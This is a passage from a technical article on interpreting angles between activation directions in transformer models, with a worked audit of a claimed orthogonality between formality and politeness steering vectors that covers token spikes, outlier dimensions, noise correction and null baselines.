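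Many current models use rotary position encodings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This restricts the permitted changes, but each pair can still have its own scale, so the example works if its two coordinates belong to different pairs.

The problem affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys with high cosine similarity to others. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that make identical predictions. Yao and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average over the model's queries, if one key replaced another. This measure is the same in both versions.

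Rescaling queries and keys doesn't change the residual stream, so this example isn't an argument against measuring angles there. But rotating the stream leaves predictions unchanged once RMSNorm's gains are moved into the neighboring weights. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to spread outliers over many coordinates.

A model and its rotated copy therefore have the same angles and predictions but different standardized cosines and rank correlations. By the standard of Yao and colleagues, those two measurements describe a particular set of weights, not the function the model computes.

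#### The objection that a model has one actual geometry

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts, even if other weights could have produced the same predictions. But they say these are facts about the one set of weights that training produced and about that training run. A more general claim requires showing that the same geometry appears when training is repeated with different random seeds.

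This seems a fair requirement, and angles in the residual stream may meet it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that independently trained transformers differ by an essentially random rotation. After he estimated that rotation from one batch of activations, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features from one model worked in another. Models that differ only by a rotation have the same angles but different coordinates. The models ranged from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M, so it is unclear whether the result holds for large models.

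### Auditing a claim of orthogonality

Suppose a paper claims that formality and politeness have orthogonal directions in layer 16 of a language model, where activations have 4,096 coordinates. For each concept, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each text and took the mean difference between the paired texts. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.03, which is within two standard deviations of zero for random isotropic directions ($2/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.031$).

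The claim is about angles, so it can hold only under rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling. Any statement of it should therefore specify the layer, the residual stream and the Euclidean inner product. The mean offset cancels because both vectors are differences. Each concept also has its own comparison texts, which avoids the problem that a shared set of neutral texts would cause.

#### Tokens

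The averages include the first token, where one coordinate is 2,600. Polite texts average 26 tokens and rude ones 20, so that coordinate of the politeness vector is −30 (2,600/26 − 2,600/20) only because the texts differ in length. If the rest of the vector has norm 5, the whole vector has norm 30.4.

Formal and informal texts are equally long, so the formality vector is almost zero in this coordinate. The spike therefore barely affects the dot product, but it makes the politeness vector six times as long, which reduces the cosine to a sixth of what it would otherwise be. When the researchers leave out the first token, the cosine rises from 0.03 to about 0.18.

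#### Outlier dimensions

Next, they calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine. After both vectors are scaled to length 1, one coordinate is 0.4 in the formality vector and −0.3 in the politeness vector, so it contributes −0.12. That coordinate responds to full stops, which are more common in the formal texts than the informal ones and less common in the polite texts than the rude ones.

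Deleting the coordinate would also remove anything it says about formality, so they rewrite the texts to contain equally many full stops within each pair. If this removes the coordinate's contribution and changes nothing else, the cosine becomes

$$\frac{0.18 + 0.12}{\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2}\,\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2}} \approx 0.34.$$

They do not whiten the activations to settle the matter, because a whitened cosine near zero would be unsurprising for almost any two concepts.

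#### Noise

Random error in a concept vector also pushes its cosines toward zero. To estimate this error, the researchers compute each vector twice, once from each half of the pairs. If the two results have a cosine of $r$, the vector from all pairs has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ with the vector that unlimited data would give. With $r = 0.8$ for formality and 0.5 for politeness, these cosines are 0.94 and 0.82. Without random error, the measured cosine of 0.34 between the two concepts would be about $0.34/(0.94 \times 0.82)$, or 0.44.

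Zeng and colleagues compared steering vectors computed from separate halves of their data. The cosine between halves was at least 0.91 for most vectors, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the emotion and spatial vectors computed from images in two models. Even at 0.45, noise shrinks a vector's cosines with other vectors by only about a fifth, so it can't explain why many of the text and image vectors in Emu3.5 were nearly orthogonal.

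#### Null baseline

The researchers still need to know which cosines unrelated concepts would produce. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits steering vectors, compares them with three kinds of random direction, and the choice makes a large difference here:

- For isotropic directions, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.016, so 0.34 looks enormous.
- For random directions within the top eight principal components, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35, so 0.34 looks ordinary. This baseline is too wide unless both concept vectors really lie in those eight dimensions.
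- Flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random preserves the unequal variance of the real data. But if the differences for a concept have an average pairwise cosine of 0.2, about 20% of the flipped average's squared length still lies along the concept's own direction. The baseline therefore contains part of the relation that it should exclude.

Researchers can get a more direct baseline by running many unrelated concepts, such as color and verb tense, through the same procedure. Suppose the cosines between these concepts' vectors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. The measured cosine of 0.34 is then 2.3 standard deviations from zero, which is moderate evidence that the formality and politeness directions overlap. For a fair comparison, the unrelated vectors should be about as noisy as the original two, and researchers should correct either all the cosines for noise or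 none.

Even if the cosine had stayed at 0.03, it would have shown only that formality and politeness are no more closely aligned than unrelated concepts in this layer. To show that the model keeps them unusually separate, the researchers would need many pairs of related concepts like these, with cosines that cluster more tightly around zero than those of unrelated concepts.
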